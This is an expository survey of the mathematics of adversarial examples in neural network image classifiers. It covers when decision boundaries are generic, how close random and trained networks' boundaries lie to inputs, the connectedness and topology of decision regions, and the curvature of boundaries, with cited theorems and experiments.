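Mathematicians use the word "generic" in two senses. In the topological sense, a property is generic if it holds on an open and dense set of networks, or at least on a set that contains a countable intersection of such sets. A set is dense if every ball in parameter space, however small, contains a member of it. In the probabilistic sense, a property is generic if it holds with probability one.

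An open and dense set can have a very small probability. If we list the rational numbers between 0 and 2 and place an open interval of length 0.01/2ⁿ around the nth one, the union of these intervals is open. It is also dense, because every interval between 0 and 2 contains a rational number. But its total length is at most 0.01, so a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 has at most a 0.5% chance of landing in it. If a property held for exactly these biases, an arbitrarily small change to the bias could give any network the property, yet at least 99.5% of networks would lack it.

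A set with probability one need not be open. A bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 is irrational with probability one, but every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Every number in a computer's standard floating-point format is rational, so all networks stored on a computer belong to a set of probability zero. A theorem about almost every real parameter could therefore in principle fail for all of them.

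Let μ be the smallest value of |F| + |∇F| on the closed cube of possible images. If μ is positive, the boundary is regular inside the cube. For a smooth network, μ depends continuously on the parameters, so networks with positive μ form an open set, and a sufficiently small rounding error cannot make μ zero. The parametric theorem can be applied on the cube's faces and edges as well as inside it. Regularity is therefore generic in both senses, but attackability at a fixed x and ε is not generic in either.

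A nonempty open set can have a very small probability, which also matters for attacks on a single network. The changes that move x strictly across the boundary form an open set, so random noise of the right size has a positive probability of crossing it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that this probability can be exponentially small in the number of dimensions. If the boundary is flat and the noise is uniform in a ball around x with a radius twice the distance to the boundary, then in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image the probability of crossing is below 10⁻¹⁹¹.

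Sutton and colleagues also tested networks that distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. For a typical pair, a gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes up to twice the size of the successful attack. Only 0.17% of the images received a different label after any of these changes, so a test with random noise could have made the networks look robust. Even that rate is far higher than a flat boundary would allow, so the flat model is only an approximation.

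### ReLU networks and networks without a final bias

The parametric theorem requires smooth scores, but for ReLU networks, varying the final bias gives a direct argument. For fixed w, a ReLU score is affine on each of finitely many flat-sided pieces. For all but finitely many final biases, the boundary is empty or consists of flat parts of codimension 1, joined at folds. A bias can be an exception only if the boundary then contains a piece, edge or corner on which the score is constant, and there are finitely many of these.

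For example, let the score be ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + b. Where both coordinates are negative, both units output zero and the score is b. If b = 0, every point in this quarter of the plane is a tie. If b = −0.01, the boundary is a bent line, and if b = 0.01, there is no boundary.

Dimension counting also works for the folds of a ReLU network. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) studies where these folds meet a data manifold of dimension m. In a two-dimensional input space, the folds are line segments that end at corner points. With probability one, the counterparts of the segments on the data manifold have dimension m − 1, and the counterparts of the corners have dimension m − 2. The folds separate the affine pieces of the score, so the network's label need not change there.

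The interval calculation requires only a continuous score, so it holds unchanged for ReLU networks. For the square with score |x₁| + |x₂| − b, the corner input (1, 0) is attackable within 0.1 when b is between 0.9 and about 1.14, which is 12% of the biases between 0 and 2.

Removing the final bias makes a much larger difference than adding kinks. Consider a ReLU network with two hidden units and no final bias, v₁ReLU(u₁·x + c₁) + v₂ReLU(u₂·x + c₂), on a space of at least two dimensions. For almost every choice of parameters, there is a region where both units output zero. The score is zero throughout that region, so the set of ties has full dimension. With a final bias, this happens for almost no network.

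Smooth networks can be affected too. If a network uses tanh activations and has no biases, its score is zero when every input coordinate is zero. An all-black image, with every pixel at 0, therefore lies exactly on the decision boundary, whatever the weights are. The gradient there is nonzero for almost all weights, so almost every network of this kind can be attacked at this image within every ε.

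## How often does a random network have its boundary close to an input?

The decision boundary of a network with random weights is usually about |x|/√d from a given input x, where d is the number of input coordinates. For an MNIST digit, that is less than 4% of the length of the image vector. Researchers have proved versions of this for deep and convolutional networks. The results don't carry over to trained networks in general, because a small, well-chosen change to the weights can move the boundary several times further away.

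### A linear classifier with random weights

The fraction of random networks that are attackable depends on the probability distribution of the weights. The simplest case is a linear score h(x) = w·x with no bias, where the d weights are independent standard normal variables. The boundary is a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to w, and its distance from x is |w·x|/|w|.

The numerator is easy to describe, since w·x is a normal variable with standard deviation |x|. We can write it as |x|Z, where Z is standard normal. The denominator is close to √d, because |w|² is the sum of d squared standard normal variables. For d = 784, √d is 28, and |w| is within 5% of that about 95% of the time. Therefore

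distance from x to the boundary ≈ |x| · |Z| / √d.

If |x| = 10, which is roughly the length of an MNIST digit, the distance is about 0.36|Z|. Half of these classifiers have their boundary within 0.24 of x. The input is attackable within ε = 0.5 when |Z| is below 1.4, which happens with a probability of about 84%. The probability is 22% for ε = 0.1 and 99.5% for ε = 1.

These figures assume that the attacker knows w. If the attacker instead picks a direction perpendicular to x before we draw the weights, a change of length 0.5 turns x by about 0.05 radians. The boundary then falls between the old and new inputs with probability 0.05/π, or 1.6%.

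As pixels are added, the distance to the boundary shrinks only relative to |x|, which grows. The absolute distance does not shrink, because |x|/√d is the root mean square of the coordinates, which stays about the same when a camera records the same scene at a higher resolution.

The theorems below prove attackability, meaning that a small change to an input can flip the classifier's output. The literature calls the flipped inputs adversarial examples, but a random classifier is right only about half the time, so its output may have been wrong before the change.

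### Why deep random networks behave similarly

If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling its input doubles its score, so h(x) = ∇h(x)·x wherever the gradient exists. The ratio |h(x)|/|∇h(x)| estimates the distance to the boundary, and would be exact if the score were linear. By this identity, the estimate equals |x| times the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) shows that with independent Gaussian weights, the gradient at x points in a uniformly random direction. The estimate therefore has the same distribution as the distance in the linear example, however many layers the network has. A random direction in 784 dimensions is almost perpendicular to x, so the score is small compared with the length of the gradient times the length of x.

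The estimate is only useful if the gradient changes little between x and the boundary. Daniely and Mehalel give a short argument based on three bounds, each of which holds with high probability for the networks they study:

- The score at x is at most a in absolute value.
- The gradient at x has length at least C.
- Within a distance 2a/C of x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

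The gradient then has length at least 2C/3 throughout that ball. If the score at x is positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the score by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3. The score started at a or less, so it becomes negative.

The third bound is the hardest to prove for ReLU networks, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. But in a wide network, a short move switches only a small share of the units, so the jumps add up to a small change in the gradient.

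### The theorems and their assumptions

Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with a fixed input x and failure probability δ, one step along the gradient flips the sign of the score with probability at least 1 − δ. The step's length is at most c|x|√(log(1/δ)/d), where c grows exponentially with the number of layers. The new score is at least as large in absolute value as the old one, so the step does more than barely cross the boundary.

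Montanari and Wu, whose theorem allows any width, show only that the score is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction around x. This is hard to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the score. But the first hidden layer's response to x depends only on the part of each weight vector parallel to x. The perpendicular part is independent of that response, so the proof can treat it as a new random draw.

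For two-layer networks, their proof also gives the limiting probability that a step of a given length succeeds. With ReLU, this is the probability that |Z| is below ε√d/|x|, the same as in the linear example. The 84% figure therefore also applies approximately to very wide two-layer ReLU networks, since the formula is a limit for large d.

Results for convolutional networks took longer to prove because these networks use the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they have far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected network of the same size. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist if the first layer is convolutional and random, whatever layers follow it. Daniely and Mehalel then showed that adversarial examples exist at a smaller distance, on the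 order of |x|/√d, and that one gradient step is enough to find one. They used a Fourier decomposition to split each convolutional layer into small blocks that act separately, which let them bound how much the layer can stretch any input.

| Result | Activation | Width and depth | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | Fixed depth; all widths above a power of the logarithm of the largest | Order \|x\|/√d |
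| Montanari and Wu | Almost any continuous, non-constant function | Fixed depth; all widths grow with d, at any rate | Anything that grows faster than \|x\|/√d, however slightly |
| *Existence of Adversarial Examples* | Sigmoid-shaped | No limits after the first layer | Larger than order \|x\|/√d |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Twice differentiable, so not ReLU | Fixed depth; each layer has fewer channels than the last, by a constant factor | Order \|x\|/√d, if most pixels are not near zero |

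Daniely and Mehalel's theorem holds with probability at least 0.95. They conjecture that a similar proof would work for ReLU.

The width conditions are far from practical. In their proof, Bartlett and colleagues assume that the smallest width is at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) · log(1/δ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, this requires more than 10⁷⁰⁰ units. The theorem is best read as describing the limit of large width, and experiments are needed to find out whether networks of realistic size behave the same way.

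Some restriction on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network becomes almost constant if its depth grows as a suitable power of d, so it has no boundary near x. Montanari and Wu point out that such a network gives every input the same label. If a network assigns both labels often, its boundary must be close to most inputs drawn from certain high-dimensional distributions, but that argument relies on random inputs, which a later section covers.

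### A limit on how close the boundary comes

The boundary is also rarely much closer than |x|/√d. In the linear example, it is closer than a hundredth of that distance only 0.8% of the time. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) prove a similar lower bound for random deep networks in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*. With high probability, the distance to the boundary is at least of order |x|/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers almost any mixture of fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers, in the limit of infinite width.

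The constants are again weak, and De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not sharp. With d = 784, |x| = 10, no pooling and a failure probability of 10%, their formula guarantees a Euclidean distance of only about 0.00035. The corresponding distance in the linear example is 0.045, about 130 times as large.

The guarantee is much better for a direction chosen before the weights are drawn. With the same numbers, a move of 0.61 in such a direction crosses the boundary with probability at most 10%. This fits the linear example, where a change chosen in advance almost always failed.

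They also attacked 200 random residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, at ten random inputs each. The median distance followed the predicted scaling once inputs had about 100 coordinates or more. So the scaling seems to hold at ordinary sizes, even though the proofs require enormous networks or infinite width.

### Random weights are not trained weights

The main objection to this argument is that nobody uses a network with random weights as a classifier. The argument relies on the gradient being almost perpendicular to the input, and training on that input may change the angle between them.

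In the linear example, a modest change to w moves the boundary much farther from x. Suppose x is a positive training example with |x| = 10, and w starts with a length of about 28. Training then adds to w a vector of length 5 in the direction of x. The score becomes 10(Z + 5), while |w| rises only to about 28.4, so the average distance to the boundary becomes about 1.8. The share of classifiers that can be attacked within a distance of 0.5 falls from 84% to about 0.02%.

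The new distance is only about five times |x|/√d, so a theorem about the order of magnitude could still hold. But that theorem may be of little use for predicting whether an attack of a particular size succeeds.

Training can also bring the boundary closer to an input. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives the example of a network that learns to return the last bit of a string. Flipping that one bit always changes the label, whereas a typical random network on n bits needs about √(n/log n) flips.

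### Networks that stay close to their random start

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved a theorem that covers trained networks. In lazy training, a very wide network fits its data while its weights barely move from their random starting values. Theorists often study this regime because they can prove that such networks learn and generalise.

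The theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units and inputs of length 1 in d dimensions. During training, each unit's weight vector may move at most C₀/√m from its random starting value, for some constant C₀. With high probability over the starting values, one gradient step of order 1/√d on a given input x flips its label, for all permitted final weights at once. The result therefore holds for any training method that keeps the weights within this limit, including adversarial training.

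The proof again compares the score with its gradient. The score is 1/√m times a sum of m terms. Each term changes by at most C₀/√m, so the score changes by at most C₀. Only about √m of the m units can switch on or off, so the gradient still has length at least √d/4. The boundary therefore stays within a distance of order 1/√d from x, but the constant grows with C₀.

The theorem also requires the width m to lie between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to unspecified constants. If those constants are 1, no width satisfies both limits until d reaches about three million. Wang and colleagues tested much smaller networks, with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units, on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST. They shrank the images to vary d from 25 to 784. The networks had test errors below 1%, and the smallest successful step still scaled as 1/√d.

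A second experiment used adversarial training and kept the weights near their starting values. With 1,000 units and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack dropped sharply to zero once the attack size passed about 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-size images.

They then fixed the attack size at 0.2 and let the weights move further. Once the limit on each unit's movement exceeded about 25/√m, none of the attacks on the trained networks succeeded. For m = 1,000, that limit is 0.79, less than 3% of the typical starting length of a weight vector. So the theorem applies to some accurate trained networks, but only very close to the random start, and robust networks exist just outside that region, at least for telling 0 from 1.

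### Training that moves the weights further

Two results about gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) hold even when the weights move far from their initial values. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic or exponential loss. Once the training loss is small enough, the direction of the weights is known to converge to one that satisfies the optimality conditions of a maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

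In the settings they consider, every network that satisfies these conditions is vulnerable to small changes, even though a robust network exists that fits the same data. A network can therefore have a large margin in weight space while its decision boundary lies close to the inputs. According to Montanari and Wu, the result covers at most about √d training examples, which would be 28 for MNIST-sized images. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) adds that such networks can also generalise well, so their vulnerability doesn't mean that training failed.

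For deeper networks, the evidence is experimental. De Palma and colleagues trained residual networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and to separate two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. On MNIST, the distance from real images to the boundary was about the same as for random networks. On CIFAR-10, training reduced it by a factor of about three. The distance in random networks was therefore a rough guide to the distance in trained ones in both cases, though a factor of three matters a lot to an attacker with a fixed limit on perturbation size.

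They conjecture that their guarantee extends to trained networks under suitable assumptions about the data. They can already extend it to one idealised kind of training, which draws a random network from those that agree with the training labels. If the true labels come from the same kind of random network, then the trained network, averaged over the possible labels, has the same distribution as an untrained one. But there is no reason to think that real labels, such as which photographs show pandas, come from a random network.

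### When every network of a fixed size is unstable

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić construct data for which every accurate ReLU network of a given size is unstable, although a larger network is both accurate and stable. Their result therefore doesn't depend on how training chooses the weights.

The correct label depends only on the first coordinate x₁. It is 1 if a/x₁, rounded up, is odd, and 0 otherwise, where a is a constant between 1/2 and 1. The label therefore alternates faster and faster as x₁ approaches zero. The possible inputs form a sequence numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with

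x₁ = a/(k + 1 − κ),

where κ is a constant between 1/4 and 3/4. Inputs with odd k have label 0 and those with even k have label 1. The second coordinate is 0 for odd k and a tiny number δ for even k, and all other coordinates are zero. The probability of drawing input k falls roughly as k^(−3/2). The theorem fixes the attack size ε first and then makes δ smaller than ε.

As in Prach and Lampert's example, a small network can label all these inputs correctly by using one tiny coordinate, which an attacker can erase with a change of size δ. The inputs then all lie on a line, and their correct labels still alternate along it.

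A ReLU network of fixed size can't fit labels that alternate too many times along a line. With one hidden layer of ten units, its score along the line has at most 11 straight pieces, so it crosses the decision threshold at most 11 times. If 100 points along that line have alternating labels, the network misclassifies at least 44 of them. If it was accurate on the original data, these errors must be on inputs that the attacker changed.

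The full theorem covers ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers and any fixed widths, as long as the sample is large enough. With high probability, a single change shorter than ε, affecting at most two coordinates, then causes errors on a chosen number of the training and validation inputs. This holds for every choice of weights, so it covers networks trained by gradient descent, adversarial training or any other procedure that keeps the size fixed. It does not cover procedures that enlarge the network as the data grow, and it applies only to the distributions constructed for the proof.

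The theorem also requires a very large sample. The sample size must exceed a constant, about four million in the proof, times the 3/2 power of the product of the layer widths, each increased by 1. Even with a failure probability of one half, the ten-unit network needs about 145 million examples before the theorem guarantees a single error. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units needs about 4 × 10¹⁵, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images.

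The larger, stable network's output depends only on the first coordinate, so changing the second has no effect. But inputs with opposite labels get closer together as x₁ approaches zero, so the network's guaranteed radius has to shrink as the sample grows. For the 145 million examples above, split equally between training and validation, the theorem guarantees a radius of only about 10⁻⁵⁹.

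## What topology do the decision regions of trained networks have?

In experiments on trained image classifiers, each decision region has appeared to be a single connected piece, and researchers could fill in almost every loop they drew inside one without leaving the region. These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small isolated pockets. But a connected region can still have its boundary very close to every input, so the results don't show that networks are safe.

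### Paths between images with the same label

The images that a network labels "puma" could form one large region or thousands of small, separate ones, each around a few training images. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) tested this by trying to build paths between images with the same label. The algorithm starts with a straight line between two images. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm takes its midpoint and, if that has the wrong label, moves it by the smallest change that restores the right one. It then repeats this process on each half of the path until every sampled point has the right label.

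The experiment used CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and tested 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first setting, both images were ordinary photographs with the same predicted label. In the second, one image was a photograph from another region that an adversarial change had moved into this one. In the third, one image was random noise that had been moved into the region in the same way. The results suggested that a path within the region always connects the two images, and three other networks behaved similarly. So an adversarial example labelled "puma" seems to lie in the same connected piece as ordinary photographs of pumas.

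The paths were almost straight, on average only 0.01% longer than the straight-line distance. That allows small detours, such as a single bend in the middle that moves the midpoint sideways by 0.7% of the distance between the images. Some detours are necessary, because a random point on the straight line between two images in a region lies in that region only about 80% of the time. The regions are therefore not convex, since a convex region contains the whole line between any two of its points.

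Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, set a stricter test by looking for paths along which the network always gives the class a probability of at least 99.9%. They took the worst point on the straight line between two inputs, improved it by gradient descent while keeping it in the hyperplane perpendicular to the line, and repeated this on the new segments where necessary. They found a path for every pair they tried to connect. One path joined a photograph of a golf ball to a photograph of a revolver that had been altered so that GoogLeNet labelled it "golf ball".

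Vrabel and colleagues measured how far the probability of the class fell along straight lines between images, using 5,000 pairs of real images and 5,000 pairs of a real and an adversarial image. The lowest probability on each line had a median of about 17% for the real pairs and 0.25% for the pairs with an adversarial image. They used this difference to detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, their detector was right 93.7% of the time against the strong Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 86.8% for the best earlier method they tested. Against a simple one-step attack, it was right 69.8% of the time, while an earlier method reached 99.6%.

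Vrabel and colleagues also found a path in an untrained network, so connectedness may be due more to high dimension than to training. They conjecture an explanation based on percolation theory, which studies when random cells join into large clusters. They divide the input space into tiny cubes and suppose that each has a random score. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a cube has 6,144 neighbours. Even if only 1% of cubes have a matching score, about 61 of those neighbours match, and chains of matching cubes almost always join up. This is not a theorem, because the scores of neighbouring cubes in a real network are not independent, but they expect the dependence to help the chains join.

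### Filling loops with surfaces

A connected region can still have a hole, but not every hole stops a loop from shrinking. In three dimensions, a loop can slide off a ball, as in the first section, but not off an infinitely long wire. In d dimensions, the counterpart of the wire is an obstacle of codimension 2, which may also be thickened. Cutting small round pockets of another label out of a simply connected region therefore leaves it simply connected when d is at least 3. (These are holes in a decision region, whereas Barati and colleagues were concerned with holes in the whole input domain.)

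Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for obstacles of this kind. They took four images with the same predicted label and joined them into a loop, using the path algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues. They then tried to span the loop with a surface inside the region:

1. Start with one four-cornered patch that blends the four images.
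2. Check the label at a grid of points on the patch.
3. If any label is wrong, cut the patch into four, and move any new interior corner with the wrong label back into the region.
4. Repeat until every patch either passes the grid check or is very small and has four correctly labelled corners.

"Very small" means that the corners are at most half a grey level apart, averaged over all pixels, where a grey level is one of 256 brightness steps. If some patches still fail at the 14th level of cutting, the loop counts as unresolved.

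The ImageNet networks included convolutional networks and transformers, with one loop for each of 1,000 labels. The other networks were small convolutional ones for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Networks | Loops tested | Loops filled |
|---|---|---|
| Six trained on ImageNet | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Two trained on CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two with random weights | 1,520 | 877 |

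Some loops were much harder to fill than others. The first patch passed without cutting in 41.5% of cases for the transformer Swin-T, but in only 6.5% for the convolutional network DenseNet-121, whose finished surfaces had about 24,000 patches on average.

Finer patches might resolve the 643 remaining loops in the random-weight result, so it does not show that those regions have holes. The comparison with trained networks is also imperfect. One untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average score to get varied labels, and this changes the classifier.

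They also tested whether their procedure fails when it should, using an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a ring in two coordinates, and the other 3,070 coordinates could take any value. The procedure correctly failed to fill the loop around the hole at every tested radius of half a grey level or more, but at a quarter of a grey level or less it wrongly reported the loop as filled. Half a grey level at every pixel is a Euclidean distance of about 0.11 for a CIFAR-100 image and 0.76 for an ImageNet image, so the procedure could miss holes about the size of a small adversarial perturbation.

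A denser check of two finished ImageNet surfaces found the wrong label at six of 8,450 points. All six were in patches that were exempt from the grid check because they were so small. In tests at other resolutions, 13 of 588 attempts failed because the procedure could not move a corner back into the region.

### What a finite number of successes can establish

The claim that a region is connected covers every pair of points in it, and the claim that it is simply connected covers every loop. Experiments test only finitely many pairs and loops, and they check each path or surface at only finitely many points.

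The gaps between points on a path are the easier problem. Suppose that neighbouring points are a distance s apart and the score has Lipschitz constant L. If the score is above Ls/2 at every sampled point, it is positive along the whole path, because no point on the path is more than s/2 from a sample. Fawzi and colleagues spaced their samples at a ten-thousandth of the distance between the images but did not make this check, and they acknowledge that the boundary could cross the path between neighbouring samples. The check would be hardest to pass at the corrected midpoints, because the smallest correction leaves a point almost on the boundary, where the score is close to zero.

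Untested pairs may fail even if every tested pair succeeds. If 1,000 random pairs all succeed, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Suppose each region had an island containing a share q of its images. A random pair would be split between the island and the rest with probability 2q(1 − q), so the result is compatible with islands that hold up to about 0.15% of the images. Sampling photographs would never detect an island that contains none. These bounds do not apply to the ImageNet loops, because Swaminathan and Akgün used the first four suitable images for each label instead of drawing them at random.

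### Networks whose regions must be connected

Some narrow networks provably have connected decision regions. For example, if a network takes a single real input and has one unit per layer and a strictly increasing activation, its score can only rise or only fall as the input increases, so each region is an interval. With two units in a layer, a network can compute the score |x| − 1, which is positive on two separate intervals, x < −1 and x > 1.

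Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved a general version. Every decision region is connected under these conditions:

- The first hidden layer is no wider than the input, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- The activation is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. The leaky ReLU, which returns t when t is positive and a small multiple of t otherwise, is an example.
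- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the points where a given class has the highest score form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex and therefore connected. Undoing the activation keeps this set connected because the inverse of the activation is continuous. Undoing the matrix multiplication also keeps it connected because, under the conditions on width and rank, the result is a copy of the set extended in every direction that the matrix maps to zero. Repeating these two steps for each layer shows that the class's decision region in input space is connected.

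Almost all weight matrices have full rank, but the other conditions are restrictive. Nguyen and colleagues give one counterexample with the ordinary ReLU and another in which a layer of width 2 follows a layer of width 1. For networks with a single hidden layer, their result doesn't require the activation to take every real value, so it also covers softplus.

Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved a weaker result that covers ReLU networks. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a decision region is unbounded. A network with two inputs and at most two units per layer therefore can't have the unit disc as a decision region. With one more unit, a bounded piece becomes possible. According to *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026), Grigsby and Lindsey proved that a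 decision region has at most one bounded piece if the network has a single hidden layer of width d + 1, where d is the input dimension.

Both width theorems concern the space of all real inputs, but pixel values have a limited range. Beise and colleagues give an example of a decision region that splits into separate pieces when inputs are restricted to a square. A path that connects two images without leaving their decision region may therefore have to pass through inputs that are not valid images.

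These theorems do not explain the experiments on image classifiers. The first layer of Swaminathan and Akgün's CIFAR-100 networks maps 3,072 inputs to 65,536 outputs, so the networks are far too wide for the theorems to apply, and any connectedness of their decision regions must have another cause.

### Bridges through another class

Nguyen and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise when a network is forced to connect separate parts of a class. If the correct region for a class has separate pieces, a narrow network's region for that class must also include a bridge between them. The network mislabels any inputs on the bridge that belong to another class.

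They illustrated this with rotated copies of one MNIST image of a 1. Rotations of up to 5 degrees either way formed the red class, and rotations of 15 to 20 degrees either way formed the blue class, so the blue class had a piece on each side of the red one. They trained a network with 784 hidden units, the most the theorem allows, and it fitted every training image. They then altered a red image slightly so that the network labelled it blue, and drew straight lines from it to a blue image in each piece. The network labelled the images along both lines blue with high confidence, although many of them looked like red-class images.

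The theorem guarantees that a bridge exists, but not that it passes close to red images. In a 784-dimensional space, the bridge could go around them, through inputs that look like neither class. In the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues chose an adversarial example as the midpoint of the path. The result shows that a bridge can run through an adversarial example, but not that the network's narrowness created the adversarial example. Training a wider network on the same images would have tested that better.

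They advise making at least one layer wider than the input, which allows a network to represent decision regions made of separate pieces. This is not enough to defend against adversarial examples, because many ordinary image networks already have such a layer and are still easy to attack.

### Is the boundary fractured?

By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions* (Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, 2022) describes the boundary as "highly fractured", with adversarial examples in lower-dimensional "cracks" around every image.

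For one image, they generated many adversarial examples with the same attack and recorded the range of values at each changed pixel. The pixels with the widest ranges defined a box, from which they sampled 1,000 images. They built six boxes around a handwritten 1, each from a different attack. One box varied only 35 pixels, and the attacked network mislabelled 81% of the samples from it. It labelled every sample from two of the other boxes correctly.

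Shu and colleagues conjecture that the cracks together have zero probability and that the network is discontinuous at their edges. This would explain how a network can misclassify very few test images even though each one has adversarial examples near it.

The conjectures conflict with the continuity of standard networks. If a continuous score has the wrong sign at an adversarial example, it also has the wrong sign throughout some ball around it. A ball has the full dimension of the input space, so adversarial examples cannot be confined to lower-dimensional sets unless their scores are exactly tied. The boxes had fewer dimensions because the method kept all other pixels fixed.

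The second conjecture is true of labels, but only in a sense that makes it true of every classifier with two labels, including a linear one. Shu and colleagues also prove that, if the data distribution is continuous, two networks that differ only on countably many lower-dimensional sets have the same expected error. The theorem is correct but has little bearing on standard networks, because if two continuous networks give an input different labels and neither has a tie there, they also disagree on a ball around it.

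A weaker version of the first conjecture may be right. A set can have positive volume and still be too small to show up in random tests, as in Sutton and colleagues' calculation for random noise. Natural images may also lie on a surface that does not intersect the wrongly labelled set. Either possibility would explain high test accuracy without any discontinuity.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 by Paiton and colleagues are evidence against another kind of fracturing, in which the boundary has many small, separate pieces near each image. Around each test image, they found up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, then tried random mixtures of those directions. The boundary was usually close in the mixed directions too, and they conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated.

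Shu and colleagues give stronger evidence about training runs. They trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random starts, then attacked one of them. For three of the six attacks, the adversarial examples always fooled the attacked network but never fooled any of the other nine. The fine details of a boundary near an image can therefore depend on the random start, even when the networks have nearly the same test accuracy.

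### The topology of a network's internal responses

Some research on topology and adversarial examples studies a graph of the network's activity rather than its decision regions. It uses persistent homology, which tracks how the graph's pieces and holes change as a threshold varies. The nodes are the network's units, and the weight of an edge is the absolute value of a unit's activation multiplied by the connection's weight, so each input produces its own graph.

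The method adds edges from heaviest to lightest and records when connected pieces appear and merge. The list of these events is the persistence diagram. For example, if the edge between units A and B has weight 0.9, the edge between C and D has weight 0.5, and the edge between B and C has weight 0.2, then one piece appears at 0.9, a second appears at 0.5, and they merge at 0.2.

In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton trained a simple classifier on the pieces of these graphs. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it recovered the correct class for 70% to 83% of adversarial examples that the original networks had all mislabelled. The graphs evidently retain a lot of information about the original image. The extra edges in an adversarial example's graph did not match those typical of the class that the network wrongly chose.

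In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) kept only the network connections whose weights had grown least during training. They suspected that adversarial examples rely on these connections more than ordinary images do. Persistence diagrams of the resulting graph differed between clean and adversarial inputs. A detector based on these diagrams beat two established methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and roughly matched them on CIFAR-10.

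These findings may help detect attacks, but they cannot show whether a decision region is connected. If you multiply a hidden layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 in a ReLU network and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the scores stay the same for every input, and so do the decision regions. But the edges into that layer become ten times heavier, which can change the order in which the method adds them and therefore the persistence diagram. Gebhart and colleagues infer from their graphs that decision boundaries are "sponge-like", but this does not follow, because the diagram can change while the boundary stays the same.

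### Connected regions with a boundary close to every input

A region can be connected even if its boundary is close to every input. For example, two ribbons, one for each label, can wind around each other in a spiral and fill the plane. If each ribbon is 0.02 wide, every input is within 0.01 of the boundary. Yet both regions are connected and simply connected, and the signed distance to the boundary is a continuous score whose sign gives the label.

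Real data can lie close to a boundary without such an elaborate shape. In an example from the first section, a flat boundary runs close to every data point. Conversely, a region made of two separate discs of radius 1 is disconnected, but data at the centres of the discs are one unit from the boundary. Swaminathan and Akgün also treat connectedness and closeness to the boundary as separate properties. Predicting whether a small attack will succeed requires measuring the boundary near real images, where Fawzi and colleagues found it to be flat in most directions.

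## How close and how curved are boundaries near real inputs?

In the CIFAR-10 networks measured so far, the boundary is close to a typical image in dozens of perpendicular directions. It is nearly flat in most directions and noticeably curved in a few. Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the image and flattens it. These measurements do not show that curvature makes networks vulnerable, partly because geometry alone links curvature to distance.

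### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and a distance r from the input x, and let u be the unit vector that points straight at it. A change of length t in a unit direction v makes progress t(v·u) towards the boundary, so it crosses when

t = r / (v·u).

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector v in n dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. If u is the unit vector pointing from the input to the nearest boundary point, at distance r, then the size of v·u is typically about 1/√n. Reaching the boundary in a random direction therefore takes a distance of about r√n.

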